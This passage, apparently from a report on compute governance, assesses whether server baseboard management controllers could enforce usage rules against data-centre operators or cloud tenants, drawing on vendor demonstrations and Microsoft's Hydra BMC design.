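The BMC might be a natural place to enforce governance because it controls power and collects readings. Petrie and Aarne considered using its removable card for this but preferred the network card. Converge Digest describes an AMD-based server with a card from the chip company Axiado that follows the DC-SCM 2.0 standard. Electronics Media reports that Axiado also showed cards combining a BMC and a root of trust in NVIDIA GB200 servers. Both were vendor demonstrations, and neither tested whether the card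 could resist tampering by the server's owner.

For a BMC to enforce rules against its own operator, several things would have to be true:

- Someone other than the operator would choose the BMC's firmware and be able to verify it.
- The administrator's password would no longer control every function. An administrator could restart a server but not change its usage records.
- The GPUs would sign their readings, or an outside meter would confirm them.
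- The GPUs would stop if the BMC was missing or had been replaced. Otherwise the operator could swap the card for an ordinary one.
- A seal would show whether anyone had opened the server.

Microsoft and Nuvoton's Hydra BMC comes close to the separation of powers that this requires. It has an internal root of trust that controls which connections the rest of the BMC can use. Russinovich describes how the root of trust can give the BMC temporary access to a debug connection only after the BMC proves that its firmware is trustworthy. In Microsoft's own data centres, though, the operator decides what counts as trustworthy. A regulator would need to control that decision.

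Making GPUs depend on the BMC would also make BMC failures more disruptive. If each BMC failed once in ten years on average, a data centre with 12,500 servers would have about three failures a day, and each would stop eight working GPUs until someone replaced the card. If the GPUs already sign their readings and can stop themselves, they do most of the enforcement, and the BMC does little more than carry messages.

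The BMC is better suited to enforcing rules on a cloud company's tenants, who normally have no access to it. The company could use the BMC to record a rented machine's power use and shut the machine down if the tenant broke the rules, and nothing the tenant installed on the host should be able to prevent this. That depends on the company closing the channel from the host to the BMC and fixing login flaws promptly, so ordinary hardening does support governance in this case. The regulator would still have to trust the cloud company.
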